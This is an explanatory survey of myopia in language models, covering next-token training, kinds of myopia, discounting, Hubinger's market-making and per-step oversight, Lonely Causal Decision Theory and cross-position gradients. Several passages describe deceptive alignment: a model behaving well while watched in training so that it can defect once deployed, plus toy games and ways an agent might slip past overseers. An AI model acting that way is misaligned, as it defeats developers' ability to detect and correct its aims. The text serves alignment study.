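# Myopia in sequence models: how far it comes in degrees, and whether it can be fully enforced

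## Next-token training and the different things "myopic" can mean

AI researchers call a system myopic when what it computes or chooses serves only its immediate output, not later ones. The term comes up most often for sequence models, which read a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict at each position which token comes next. Large language models such as GPT-3 are sequence models. Their basic training scores them one token at a time, so one might expect them to be myopic. Some researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, have hoped to use myopia as a safety property.

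People disagree about whether the hope is sound. Some think a change to the training procedure can enforce myopia exactly. Others think ordinary sequence models are only partly myopic, because some of the computation at each position serves later predictions. Sceptics argue that even a time horizon of zero doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour. The dispute is partly verbal, because people have used "myopic" for several properties, and a model can have one of them without the others.

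### How a language model learns to predict

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. In pretraining, the long first phase of training, developers run the network over a very large body of existing text. At each position the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the training program looks up how much probability went to the token that actually came next. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, write the resulting penalty in the standard way:

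L = − Σᵢ log p(xᵢ₊₁ | x₁, …, xᵢ)

Here p(xᵢ₊₁ | x₁, …, xᵢ) is the probability the model gives the true next token, given all the tokens before it. The sum is the next-token loss. With natural logarithms, a position adds about 0.11 to the sum if the model gave the true token a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 if it gave 0.1. Training repeatedly nudges the network's parameters in a direction that lowers the sum.

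Each term in that sum scores only the prediction of the next token, which is why people call the objective myopic. But the sum covers every position in the text, and the same parameters are used at all of them.

Each position starts with a vector that represents the current token. A stack of layers transforms this vector, and its value at any stage is called the position's hidden state. A matrix converts the last hidden state into one score per vocabulary item, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The layers also contain attention, which gives each position a weighted mixture of information from the hidden states of other positions. A causal mask restricts attention to the current position and earlier ones. Without the mask, a position could copy the token it was supposed to predict, because the network receives the whole training text at once.

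Two features of this design matter for myopia. Every position gets the same amount of computation, a single pass through the stack, as Noci and colleagues point out. A comma that anyone could have foreseen gets as much as the first digit of a difficult sum. And whatever the network computes at the comma stays available, through attention, when it reaches the sum. (The training signal travels back along the same connections, and the case for partial myopia starts from there.)

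During pretraining, the model always reads the true text, whatever it predicted. If it gives "an" a probability of 0.9 and the text has "a", it incurs the penalty for that position, then predicts the next token from "a". Researchers call this teacher forcing. When the model is used to generate text, the program instead samples a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the context, and runs the model again, so a poor choice stays in the context for everything that follows. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, take up an earlier suggestion that teacher forcing weakens the pressure to plan, because the model receives the right article even if it failed to foresee it.

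### "A tiger" or "an orangutan"

The choice between "a" and "an" is the standard small example in this debate. English uses "an" before a vowel sound and "a" before a consonant sound. Spelling is only a rough guide, and *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives "an hour" and "a university" as exceptions. A model has to choose the article before the word that determines it appears.

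Take a text about a zoo that breaks off after "The animal in the cage is", and assume for simplicity that an article and an animal's name follow. A model with no idea which animal it is can do no better than the general frequencies of the two forms, and "a" is far commoner. Say the split is 90 to 10 (a round figure for illustration). If the text goes on "an orangutan", the penalty at the article is −log 0.1, or 2.30. Now suppose that the model uses the preceding sentences to work out that the animal is an orangutan with probability 0.9 and a tiger with probability 0.1. It can add up the probabilities of the nouns that take each form:

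p("an") = p(orangutan) = 0.9, and p("a") = p(tiger) = 0.1

Guessing the noun lowers the penalty at the article by about 2.2, to 0.11. This calculation doesn't count accuracy on the noun. So even a model that computes only what helps it predict the next token can do better by guessing what comes after it.

Shortly after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, a participant in an online forum discussion tried this informally on GPT-3. One prompt described a fierce orange predator from India. GPT-3 was more likely to write "a", but when the participant forced "an", it continued with "Indian tiger", which kept the phrase grammatical. The other prompt described a clever orange ape from Indonesia. GPT-3 split about 55 to 45 between "a" and "an", though base rates alone would have suggested about 95 to 5, and it continued with "orangutan" either way. The participant explained the near-even split by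 saying that human writers are unsure which article to use, and that "a orangutan" appears even on reputable organisations' websites.

This evidence is weak because it comes from only two prompts, whose wording differed in more than the animal. A phrase like "colored orange" might make a model favor "a" through ordinary word statistics, even if the model wasn't anticipating the word "tiger". The participant conceded this problem and proposed a better design, in which a single artificial token at the start of the prompt would switch the answer between a word starting with a vowel and one starting with a consonant. Controlled experiments have since provided stronger evidence. Hanna and Ameisen found that the smallest Qwen-3 models always choose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model usually gets "an" right. Kim and Lee switched the article in three small models by altering an internal prediction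 of the word after it.

The forum argument that followed is more instructive than the test. The participant took the result to show that GPT-3 is not myopic. The post under discussion defines a model as myopic if all its processing, including any inference about later words, serves the loss on the next token. A reply defending the post accepted that GPT-3 was inferring the noun, but held that the model still counted as myopic because it guessed "orangutan" in order to get "an" right.

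### Three senses of the word

*How LLMs are and are not myopic*, an essay from 2023, sorts out the confusion by distinguishing three properties.

Cognitive myopia means not representing or reasoning about the future at all. Training discourages it in ordinary language models, because thinking ahead can help predict the next token. The essay gives the example of chess, where working out how the opponent would reply helps predict a strong player's next move. Noci and colleagues use "myopically" in roughly this sense when they worry that models predict the next token without reasoning about what happens several steps later.

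A model with prediction myopia, which the essay also calls value myopia, optimizes only for the accuracy of its next prediction and never sacrifices any of that accuracy to improve later predictions. This is what the forum posts meant by "myopia".

Consequence-blindness means choosing outputs without regard to the effects those outputs have on what follows.

The zoo sentence is enough to pull these apart. The table describes five imaginary models, each about to choose the article.

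| What the model does | Cognitively myopic? | Prediction-myopic? | Consequence-blind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the general frequency of "a" and "an" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guesses the noun in order to get the article right | No | Yes | Yes |
| Predicts the article a little worse because it is also preparing a fact about orangutans for a later sentence | No | No | Yes |
| Favours "a" because text about tigers is easier to continue | No | No | No |
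| Favours "a" because a zookeeper will read the output and fill the cage to match | No | Yes | No |

The model that prepares a fact for later makes sense only if its capacity is limited. If 70% of texts that begin in a certain way continue with "an", a model minimizes its expected next-token loss by giving "an" a probability of exactly 0.7, whatever comes afterwards. A network with unlimited capacity could give the right probability at every position, so it would never have to trade accuracy at one position for accuracy at another. A real network has one pass per position, and work on a later sentence may crowd out work on predicting "an". Commenters on the essay read its claim as one about limited capacity.

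The model that favours tigers because they are easy is the one that people most often confuse with its neighbour in the table. Both predict the article less well in order to predict later words better, but only this one does so by changing what the text will be about. This strategy doesn't help in pretraining. Caspar Oesterheld, in a comment on *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, shows why with a toy model. The data are triples (x, z₁, z₂), and the model has to predict z₁ from x, and then z₂ from x and z₁. Whenever z₁ is 0, z₂ is also 0, but when z₁ is 1, z₂ depends on x in a complicated way. If the model's own answer for z₁ determined what came next, the model would benefit from answering 0 too often. But the training data supply the true z₁, so leaning towards 0 makes the prediction of z₁ worse and leaves z₂ as hard to predict as before. Likewise, putting more probability on "a" doesn't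 turn a training text about an orangutan into one about a tiger.

That argument depends on the training text existing independently of the model. It weakens once the training data include text that language models wrote, and it no longer applies when developers reward a model for its own completions, as they do in later phases of training.

The zookeeper case is far-fetched, but unlike the other rows, it shows that a prediction-myopic model can still attend to consequences, provided its output can make its own prediction come true. In *AI safety via market making* (2020), alignment researcher Evan Hubinger warns more generally that pure prediction is not automatically myopic, because the truth of a prediction can depend on the predictor's output.

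### How far ahead a system looks

The table answers yes or no, but regard for the future can also come in degrees. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, has a standard measure for this. The system values a course of action at

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value. At γ = 0, everything after the present step drops out. To apply the measure to a language model, one can treat the log-probability of each true token as the reward for that step. Prediction myopia then corresponds to γ = 0. Cognitive myopia does not correspond to any value of γ, since a model with γ = 0 may still think about orangutans.

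*Open Problems with Myopia*, an earlier essay from the alignment forums, calls agents with γ = 0 "time-limited myopic" and tests the idea on an imaginary environment where pressing a button gives a reward of +1 now and −10 in the next round. If the discount applies from one round to the next, pressing is worth 1 − 10γ, so an agent presses the button only when γ is below 0.1.

Alignment researchers are interested in myopia because they worry that a patient agent could be deceptively aligned. Such a model behaves well in training because this serves aims it expects to pursue later, perhaps after its developers have deployed it and stopped correcting it. It forgoes an action its aims favour now so that training leaves those aims intact. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes deception as "sacrificing reward now for reward later", and an agent that leaves the button alone makes the same kind of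 sacrifice. An agent that puts no weight on later reward seems to have no reason to do so. If that is right, developers might be able to rule out deception by keeping a model's horizon short, even if they cannot tell what the model's ultimate aims are. The essay also lists ways this reasoning can fail, and the sceptical view of zero horizons builds on them.

Hubinger distinguishes per-episode myopia from per-step myopia. An episode is a stretch of activity with a definite end, such as one game or one debate, and a step is a single move within it. A system with per-episode myopia may plan as far as the end of the current episode but ignores everything beyond it, while a system with per-step myopia considers only the current step. A chess program that sacrifices a queen to win twelve moves later, but would never lose one game to win the next, is myopic per episode but not per step.

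Hubinger's proposal shows the practical difference. One model predicts what a person will end up thinking about a question, while a second model earns reward for arguments that shift the prediction. If the second model looks beyond the present step, it can release its information in small pieces and collect a reward for each. With per-step myopia, it should immediately present everything that helps its case.

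For deceptive alignment, the boundary between episodes matters most. A system that maximises reward across episodes can behave well in training so that it can defect in deployment, and per-episode myopia would rule this out. Hubinger still prefers the stricter per-step condition because he expects it to be easier to check. It is hard to tell whether a multi-step plan stops at the end of the episode, but to enforce per-step myopia, an overseer only has to detect any multi-step planning.

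Language models complicate both halves of this argument. If we treat each token as a step and each text as an episode, as seems natural, a model that prepares for a later sentence while predicting an easy comma violates per-step myopia. But it may still be perfectly myopic per episode, so the preparation alone isn't evidence of the far-sightedness that deception needs. The check that Hubinger has in mind also looks harder than he suggests. A detector that responds to any representation of later tokens would flag a model that guesses "orangutan" in order to choose "an", even though that model is per-step myopic. The overseer would have to establish what the model uses the guess for.

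### A myopic objective and a myopic model

All these definitions can apply to the objective that developers train on, the computation that the network learns, or the behaviour that people observe. *Open Problems with Myopia* warns against the most common inference between these, from objective to computation, because myopic training might produce myopic cognition but is not sufficient for it.

The reason is that the training loss depends only on the probabilities a model gives to the true tokens, and many different internal computations could produce the same probabilities on the same texts. Two networks could have the same loss even if one computes only what serves prediction and the other, in principle, predicts well because a low training loss is useful for some longer-term aim. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* considers the first, benign case relatively likely for models trained to predict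 text, compared with models trained on other goals, but does not guarantee it.

Inferring a model's computation from its behaviour is no safer. The forum post that prompted the GPT-3 test had reported an experiment on InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. More than 1,000 prompts asked for a random choice between two statements labelled "A" and "B", and in many of them one statement was offensive. Three of the four models were biased against the letter attached to the offensive statement. Since the letters are neutral, the experimenters at first concluded that the models were looking ahead to the words that would follow. They later withdrew this conclusion because a model might have learned to avoid any token close to offensive text in the prompt, which requires no looking ahead.

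Far-sighted behaviour can also come from the text that a model imitates. People plan, and some scheme for power, so a good predictor of human writing will produce plans and schemes when the context calls for them. According to *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, this holds even for a fully consequence-blind predictor, although the actions it predicts are aimed at gaining power for the character in the text, not for the predictor.

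Checking the computation directly would avoid these inferences. The essay says that finding a way to enforce or verify some myopic criterion inside a model would be a huge success, but that it is not clear how to do it. For prediction myopia, there is at least a concrete proposal, which is to cut the paths by which later losses influence earlier computation during training.

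## The case that myopia can be enforced exactly

Programmers call such a cut a stop-gradient. Training adjusts each parameter according to a gradient, a measure of how the loss would change if the parameter changed slightly. A stop-gradient makes the program ignore one route by which the parameter affects the loss. Abram Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) treats this as a case of what he calls partial agency, in which a system optimises through some channels of influence and not others, even when using the others would improve its score. Myopia is the form of partial agency in which the neglected channel runs through the future.

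### Optimising in some directions only

Demski's clearest example is about truth. A good predictor changes its beliefs to match the world. A weather forecaster who controlled the clouds could also reduce her errors by making it rain, but nobody wants training to reward that. A neural network's parameters θ could in principle lower the loss in both ways, so we can write the loss as L(θ, θ), where the first θ determines the predictions and the second captures any effect the network has on the data it will face. Training with a stop-gradient on the second θ differentiates the loss only with respect to the first.

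Demski argues that ordinary supervised learning, in which a network learns from questions with known answers, already behaves like this between one training example and the next. Suppose a network could make question 2 much easier by answering question 1 slightly worse, which adds 0.1 to its loss on question 1 and cuts its loss on question 2 by 2. The total loss falls by 1.9, yet training works against the trick. After question 1, the update weakens whatever caused the extra 0.1. After question 2, the update strengthens whatever produced the good answer, which need not be the part of the network that made the question easier. Other parts can benefit from the easier question without adding to the loss on question 1, and over time they displace the part that performs the trick. Reinforcement learning differs because it deliberately credits earlier actions with later rewards.

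Demski tentatively suggested that learning produces partial agency by default, because it depends on repeated attempts with feedback on each, and credit tends to go to whatever was active at the time. A system that used every channel would score better, so one might expect selection to favour it, but he did not know of a training set-up that reliably rewards full agency. A commenter proposed evolutionary algorithms, which breed new models from the best scorers, as a counterexample. The commenter withdrew this after Demski pointed out that rival models in the population would get the easier questions too.

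For language models, the argument covers only separate training examples. Within a single text, ordinary training carries a signal from later positions back to earlier ones, so enforcing myopia there requires adding the stop-gradient deliberately.

Demski also saw how myopia could fail between examples. The parasites win only if different parts of the network do the manipulating and the exploiting. If training produces an inner optimiser, a structure inside the network that searches for ways to reach a goal, that structure may get all the credit. It could also give myopic answers in training while having less myopic values. Hubinger pressed this point in the comments and added that full agents might be simpler than partial ones, and so easier for training to find. Demski granted the point about simplicity but expected manipulators to lose if training ran long enough. Another commenter, Wei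 Dai, described a model that overwrites the computer memory where its loss is stored. Such a model optimises only for the present question, yet it changes the world to fit its answer. Demski accepted that myopia is therefore a weaker property than optimising in one direction.

Demski then attempted a definition in which fₙ(i) is the weight that a system's nth decision gives to the ith reward. An agent is consistent if it uses the same weights at every decision, and myopic if its weights change from one decision to the next. In the strictest case, which he calls absolute myopia, decision n gives weight 1 to reward n and 0 to all the others. At decision 3, such an agent will ruin reward 4 for a small gain in reward 3, even though reward 4 is the only one with any weight at decision 4.

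Even this allows the zookeeper case, because a self-fulfilling prediction is rewarded at the same step. To prevent deception, Hubinger therefore wanted a stricter objective that depends on the system's output but not on what the output causes. Demski worried that one can turn any goal about the world into a goal about outputs by scoring each output on its expected results. Hubinger responded by excluding any score calculated from an output's consequences.

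### Looking for any plan at all

An objective of this kind is useful only if developers can tell whether a model has it. The per-step standard in *AI safety via market making* is therefore appealing, because an overseer has to detect only whether multi-step optimisation exists, not how much of it there is. A debating system, by contrast, is supposed to plan several moves ahead, so an overseer who finds a plan inside one has learned very little.

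Hubinger would build this check into training. A human, helped by the predicting model, judges whether that model's internal computation is still myopic, and the judgement is added to the loss as a penalty. The same goes for the second model, which produces the arguments. This is meant to discourage non-myopic computation when it first appears, before a model can fool the overseer. For this to work, the predicting model must also train on questions that matter for oversight.

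The market-making scheme resembles an older proposal by Katja Grace for paying a liar whenever his information changes your mind. Paul Christiano had given up on that proposal because a liar who looks ahead would split his information into ever smaller pieces. Hubinger counts market-making's dependence on myopia as an advantage, because he thinks almost any training scheme will need some form of myopia and this one can use the form that is easiest to verify.

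Hubinger's argument is plausible as a comparison, but he offers no experiment to support it. An overseer who finds a forbidden plan has caught a violation, but if she finds none, she can be at most as confident in that result as she is in her tools.

### Lonely Causal Decision Theory

The overseer also needs a description of what she hopes to find. *Open Problems with Myopia* suggested looking for a deliberately "dumb" decision theory, a rule for choosing acts that, among other requirements, would never lead an agent to turn itself into a different kind of agent. Causal decision theory (CDT), which picks the act with the best expected effects, meets most of the requirements but not this one. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes a modified version called Lonely Causal Decision Theory, under which an agent chooses in four steps.

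1. It starts from a causal graph of its situation, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, in which labels mark the nodes that are agents' decisions.
2. It finds every path from its present decision to any other decision, including its own later ones, and deletes the last arrow on each path.
3. It fills the gaps with a fixed prior over its own act. If it expected beforehand to take act a with probability π(a), it gives another agent's decision d the probability Σₐ π(a) p(d | a), whatever it now does.
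4. It computes the expected utility of each act in the altered graph and takes the best.

A CDT agent skips the two middle steps. A two-round game, adapted from one of the post's test problems with simplified payoffs, illustrates the difference. In the first round, the agent knows what a human will do and earns 1 for doing the same. In the second round, a match earns 10. The human chooses between two actions at random if the agent matched in the first round, and copies whatever the agent does if it didn't.

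For a CDT agent, matching in the first round is worth 1 + ½ × 10 = 6 and failing is worth 0 + 10 = 10, so it fails on purpose. An LCDT agent has deleted the arrow from its first act to the human's later choice, so it assigns the second round the same value whatever it does first. If that value is 7, matching is worth 1 + 7 = 8 and failing is worth 0 + 7 = 7, so the agent matches. A different prior would change both sums equally and leave the choice the same.

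Another test problem is closer to deceptive alignment. An agent cannot tell whether it is in training, where an overseer watches, or in deployment, where nobody does. Defecting in training pays 1 and ends the game, defecting in deployment pays 4, and cooperating throughout pays nothing. With one stage of each kind, an agent that always defects earns 1, while an agent that flips a coin at each stage earns 1.5 on average, so some patience pays. An LCDT agent has cut its link to the overseer and assumes that nothing it does in training makes a difference. Its act then matters only if it is already in deployment, where defecting is better. It always defects, and the developers discover its aims while they can still correct them. (The uncertainty is essential here. An LCDT agent that knew it was in training would be indifferent, and might cooperate.)

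The same cuts make the agent useless for some ordinary work. It expects the same approval from a human reader whatever it answers, and it has no reason to ask anyone to open a door, because it expects asking to make no difference. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* also considers a graded version, LCDT[N], which cuts a path only after it has passed through N decisions. LCDT[0] is the original, and the theory approaches CDT as N grows. At least in this family, even a small relaxation to N = 1 loses the protection, because the agent then fails early rounds on purpose to gain in the last.

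The theory also doesn't forbid thinking about the long term. An LCDT agent could begin building a factory because its prior is that its later self will probably carry on, provided no agent stands between the act and the result. Steven Byrnes, a commenter, thought this created a dilemma. If the agent's prior is that it will do nothing from now on, it has no reason to gather information or think a problem through. If its prior is that it will go on deciding as it does now, it can plan for the long term again. One of the post's authors admitted not knowing how to decide where the prior should come from, and called Byrnes's worry fair for an agent that has to solve problems directly.

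The post proposes dealing with this loss of ability by using LCDT agents as simulators. The preferred target is HCH, an imaginary arrangement in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of herself, who can consult further copies. An agent whose only goal is to output what HCH would output has no need to influence anyone, so the cuts reduce its ability very little. A CDT agent with the same goal would change its model of HCH to make the model easier to match, if it had the power to do so, but an LCDT agent sees no benefit in that change.

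### What LCDT proves

Hubinger made LCDT part of a larger argument in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021), where "prosaic" means using current machine-learning methods. He claims that LCDT is a proof of concept for a powerful optimiser that really does just imitate HCH and has no incentive to deceive. But he doubts that the final solution will look like LCDT, because LCDT needs a definition of "agent". That definition makes the model's description longer, and he expects training to favour models with short descriptions.

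The definition of an agent is also a safety problem. If the agent's model represents a person as many interacting parts, none labeled "agent", LCDT deletes no arrows and permits deceiving that person. Defenders of LCDT hope that a learned world model will contain the concept of an agent anyway, since so much human writing depends on it. They also suggest copying the human habit of seeing agents everywhere, which would err toward deleting too many arrows.

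Joe Collman, a commenter, found a problem that correct labels would not fix. Suppose you are about to press one of two buttons and an LCDT agent swaps the wires behind them. The agent has changed what your decision does without influencing the decision itself. The reply was that the agent would have no reason to hide the rewiring, so overseers could catch it in training. Collman agreed that the agent would not try to conceal anything, but he pointed out that if developers keep correcting the tricks they notice, the ones they miss will remain.

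In his other objection, an LCDT agent considers burning a kite that someone is flying. Burning it would change what that person can do next, but the agent must keep its old estimate of her next action. It must therefore either assume that burning the kite does nothing, or be nearly sure that the kite is gone while still fairly sure that she is flying it. Koen Holtman, who had worked on similar designs, replied that such a model is weird but still gives every action a score. Hubinger accepted the incoherence because it arises only when the agent makes a decision, and the agent learns about the world separately. Collman then asked what would stop the agent from deleting itself to free disk space, since it expects its future self to produce the same output regardless.

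These objections weaken LCDT more as a design for acting in the world than as an existence proof. Collman himself thought it does remove the incentives it targets but is probably too broken to be useful. Holtman considered it a usable but imperfect safety mechanism, comparable to a short time horizon. If the simulator's ability comes entirely from a learned, opaque model of HCH, and LCDT only passes on that model's output, then the guarantee covers the simple part of the system but gives little assurance about the powerful part.

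### Far-sighted work from a myopic system

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose pessimism about alignment had prompted Hubinger's post, objected to the whole idea. He argued that an AI that could change humanity's prospects would have to do something like design a nanotechnological system that works as intended over hours and days, and that such a design is far-sighted whatever the designer's components look like. John Wentworth restated the objection in terms of problems, arguing that some inherently require long horizons and that a myopic solver cannot solve them.

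Hubinger rejects the last step. His myopic system may do any amount of reasoning about distant consequences, because a good imitator of a planner must understand planning. The system is myopic because it does this reasoning in order to produce the output that matches the target. In the terms used earlier, he gives up cognitive myopia entirely and keeps a strong form of consequence-blindness.

A commenter called dxu, arguing on Yudkowsky's behalf, replied that an accurate imitation of a deceptive process will be deceptive, while an inaccurate one will lose the competence that made the process worth copying. Hubinger agreed with the first point and said that one should therefore imitate a process that isn't deceptive. People can't run HCH instead of imitating it, because that would take far too many resources. The remaining disagreement is about whether any process is both safe and capable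 enough. Hubinger suspects that HCH isn't capable enough, and would replace it with stronger myopic objectives, which he thinks are not hard to find.

Richard Ngo asked why a model trained to imitate HCH wouldn't acquire HCH's long-term goals, since it has to do the long-term planning anyway. Hubinger replied that training on imitation alone would most likely produce a model with the wrong goal. His case for exact enforcement therefore relies on a further procedure, which *A positive case* sketches, rather than on a myopic objective producing a myopic model. Developers first describe a natural class of capable agents that never deceive. They find a test for membership, use it to steer a model into the class while it is still too weak to deceive, and then train it only in ways that keep it there. If each step works, the guarantee carries over from one stage of training to the next, as in mathematical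 induction.

### Three routes to enforcement

Developers could try to enforce myopia through the training objective, through the design of the system, or by inspecting the trained model.

The objective is the easiest of these to change. One way is to cut the gradient between positions in a transformer. Another is myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), which David Lindner of Google DeepMind discusses in an interview with Filan (2025). MONA optimises each action myopically against a human's sense of whether the action is generally good, so the foresight comes from the human. Changing the objective has to close every channel through which later reward can affect earlier computation, and even then it determines only what training rewards. A reply to *Open Problems with Myopia* called it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to instil myopia by rewarding behaviour, and recommended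 incentives that act on the model's internal mechanism.

Building the restriction into the design would avoid that uncertainty, because the program would delete the arrows before each choice. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* suggests putting the decision rule on top of a learned model of the world. The designers would then need reliable labels for agents at every level of description and a defensible prior. They would also have to show that the learned model does no planning, since the rule governs only the choices made using it.

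Hubinger's argument ultimately depends on inspection, and he guesses that the membership test will be the hardest step in his plan. As with the guess at "orangutan", the test has to establish what a model uses its thinking about the future for. He doesn't require it to work on models that are already deceptive, or to recognise every myopic model. But it must recognise enough myopic models, early enough in training, for developers to have a safe model to start from.

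## The case that ordinary sequence models are myopic only in part

Ordinary pretraining has no stop-gradients between the positions of a text. In *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, janus argues that this alone keeps a model from being prediction-myopic. When a later position attends to an earlier one, the training signal travels back along the same connection and adjusts the earlier computation to make it more useful for the later prediction. Janus therefore expects trained models to balance accuracy on the next token against accuracy over the whole text. On an easy token, a model would spend most of its computation preparing for later ones. If the text poses a hard problem that the model must answer later, the model would work on it throughout the tokens in between.

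This claim is only about how training divides up the computation inside the network. Janus thinks that pretraining on human text still gives a model no incentive to choose tokens for their effects, so the model would remain consequence-blind.

### How later losses reach earlier computation

The argument becomes exact in the hands of Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* They begin by supposing that the network has a separate copy of its parameters at every position, θ₁ to θₙ. Write ℓⱼ for the loss at position j. Because of the causal mask, ℓⱼ depends on the copies up to θⱼ and on none after it. A small change to θᵢ therefore can't affect any loss before position i, but it can affect the loss at i and every loss after that:

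∂L/∂θᵢ = ∂ℓᵢ/∂θᵢ + ∂ℓᵢ₊₁/∂θᵢ + … + ∂ℓₙ/∂θᵢ

A real transformer uses the same parameters θ at all positions. All the copies are then equal, and the chain rule adds up their gradients:

∂L/∂θ = Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, where j runs from i to n

For a text with three predictions, the double sum has six terms.

| | Loss at position 1 | Loss at position 2 | Loss at position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation at position 1 | own prediction | preparation | preparation |
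| Computation at position 2 | none | own prediction | preparation |
| Computation at position 3 | none | none | own prediction |

The terms marked "preparation", where j is greater than i, make up the cross-position gradient. If a feature computed at position 1 doesn't affect the prediction there but lowers the loss at position 3, only a preparation term favours it. If the feature raises the loss at position 1 by 0.1 and lowers the loss at position 3 by 0.3, the sum of the terms still favours it. Myopic training removes the preparation terms and keeps the diagonal terms.

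Preparation for later tokens therefore comes from summing the losses in a network whose positions are connected. Without attention, all the preparation terms would be zero. A text with 1,000 predictions has 499,500 preparation terms and 1,000 diagonal terms, although these counts don't measure how large the terms are.

The loss at a later position can affect the computation at an earlier one by several routes. Position 3 may read position 1 directly, or it may read position 2, which has already read position 1. Wu and colleagues write the gradient as a sum over all such routes. Some weights turn an earlier hidden state into something a later position can read. Wu and colleagues assign these weights to the later position, so the loss there still trains them when the preparation terms are removed. A myopically trained model can therefore learn to use whatever useful features earlier positions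 computed for their own predictions. Wu and colleagues call these features breadcrumbs, and they call it pre-caching when a position computes something for later use that doesn't help its own prediction.

Using the same parameters at every position has a further effect, which Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) distinguish from pre-caching in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. They pick one hidden state and split the gradient into three parts. The direct part runs through that hidden state to the prediction at the same position, and the pre-cached part runs through it to later predictions. The third part, which they call circuit sharing, bypasses that hidden state but still changes the parameters that compute it. They prove that the three parts add up to the whole gradient.

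Suppose a network learns to work out which country a town is in because this often helps predict the very next word. The same weights also run at positions where the country doesn't help predict the next word, so the network may work it out there too, and a later position may use it. This requires no preparation term. Finding a feature that is only useful later therefore doesn't establish that training produced it for later use.

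Some mechanisms seem to need the cross-position gradient. A standard example is the induction head, which continues a repeated pattern. If "Ms Okafor" has appeared in a text and "Ms" comes up again, an induction head raises the probability of "Okafor". This takes two layers of attention. The first marks each token with the token that preceded it, and the second attends to tokens marked as preceded by "Ms".

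Rofin and colleagues built a toy task that requires such a mechanism. Each sequence begins with random tokens and continues with the tokens that most often followed "A" in the random part. In the random part, marking a token as "preceded by A" does not improve the prediction at that token, so the direct part of the gradient does not train the network to make the mark there. Circuit sharing helped, since the mark was easier to read from the hidden states of networks that shared parameters across positions. But two-layer transformers trained myopically could not learn the task, whether or not they shared parameters. Myopic training probably works better on ordinary language, where the last two words of a text predict the next one better than the last word alone. Even a myopic model should therefore keep track of the preceding token, and an induction head could use that information.

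### Which part looks ahead

Caspar Oesterheld's toy model, which predicts z₁ from x and then z₂ from x and z₁, also shows where in a network the preparation can happen. It has three parts:

y = f(x)

prediction of z₁ = g₁(y)

prediction of z₂ = g₂(y, z₁)

The shared part f turns x into an internal representation y, which both predictors use. Oesterheld shares f for efficiency, since both predictions presumably require interpreting x. Training adjusts f to lower the losses on both z₁ and z₂, but it adjusts g₁ only to lower the loss on z₁ and g₂ only to lower the loss on z₂.

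Let x be a whole number, z₁ the x-th Fibonacci number and z₂ the one after it. Suppose g₁ is large enough to compute Fibonacci numbers but g₂ is not. For x = 10, the right answers are 55 and 89. One might expect g₁ to help by encoding the ninth number, 34, in the decimals of its answer, 55.0000000000034. Then g₂ would only have to add 55 and 34.

Training does not produce this trick, for two reasons. First, g₂ receives the true z₁ from the data, which is 55 with nothing hidden in it. Second, even if g₂ received the output of g₁, training would remove the extra decimals, because they make g₁'s answer slightly wrong and only the loss on z₁ adjusts g₁.

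By contrast, if the shared part f can compute 34, the loss on z₂ will reward it for putting the number into y, where g₂ can read it. If y has little room, this may leave less for what g₁ needs. Oesterheld concludes that when resources are tight, f will sometimes give up accuracy on one prediction to improve the other, and that when z₁ is easy to predict, f will use most of its resources on z₂.

| Part | Losses that adjust it | Does training push it towards prediction myopia? | Does training push it towards consequence-blindness? |
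|---|---|---|---|
| f | z₁ and z₂ | No | Yes, as long as g₂ reads the true z₁ |
| g₁ | z₁ | Yes | Yes, even if g₂ reads the model's own z₁ |
| g₂ | z₂ | Yes, since nothing comes after it | Yes, for the same reason |

Training doesn't push f or g₁ towards cognitive myopia. If predicting z₁ well requires working out z₂ first, g₁ will learn to do that, just as a language model can guess that "orangutan" is coming in order to predict "an" before it.

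In a transformer, the output of the last layer resembles g₁. Later positions attend only to the hidden states that enter each layer, so no other position attends to the last layer's output. The hidden states below it resemble f, because the network uses them for predictions at both their own position and later ones. Even a single position in an ordinary transformer is therefore myopic in its last layer's output but not in the hidden states below it, so neither "myopic" nor "non-myopic" describes the whole model correctly.

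### The objection that there is nothing to trade

Janus's argument faces a serious mathematical objection. The next-token loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the lowest expected loss by reporting the true probabilities. The loss on a whole text is just the sum of its next-token losses:

−log p(x₁, …, xₙ) = −log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

During pretraining, the context at every position comes from the training text, whatever the model predicted before, so each prediction appears in exactly one term of the summed loss. Every term, and therefore the total, is lowest when the model gives the true conditional probabilities. This means the best next-token predictor is also the best whole-text predictor, so it is hard to see how a model could improve its prediction of the whole text by doing worse on the next token.

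David Scott Krueger, a commenter on *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, asked whether janus was claiming that the sacrifice would happen even with infinite capacity, and requested a concrete example if so. Oesterheld replied that he didn't read the essay as claiming this and didn't think it would be true. On his reading, some intermediate computations serve both the next token and, say, the twentieth, and the network has to prioritize between them only because its capacity is limited.

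A small calculation shows how this answers the objection. Let x consist of two independent fair coin flips, a and b. The first target, z₁, equals a with probability 0.9, and the second, z₂, always equals b. The losses below assume that g₁ and g₂ make the best possible use of what f passes on.

| f passes on | Loss on z₁ | Loss on z₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| only a | 0.33 | 0.69 | 1.02 |
| only b | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
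| both | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |

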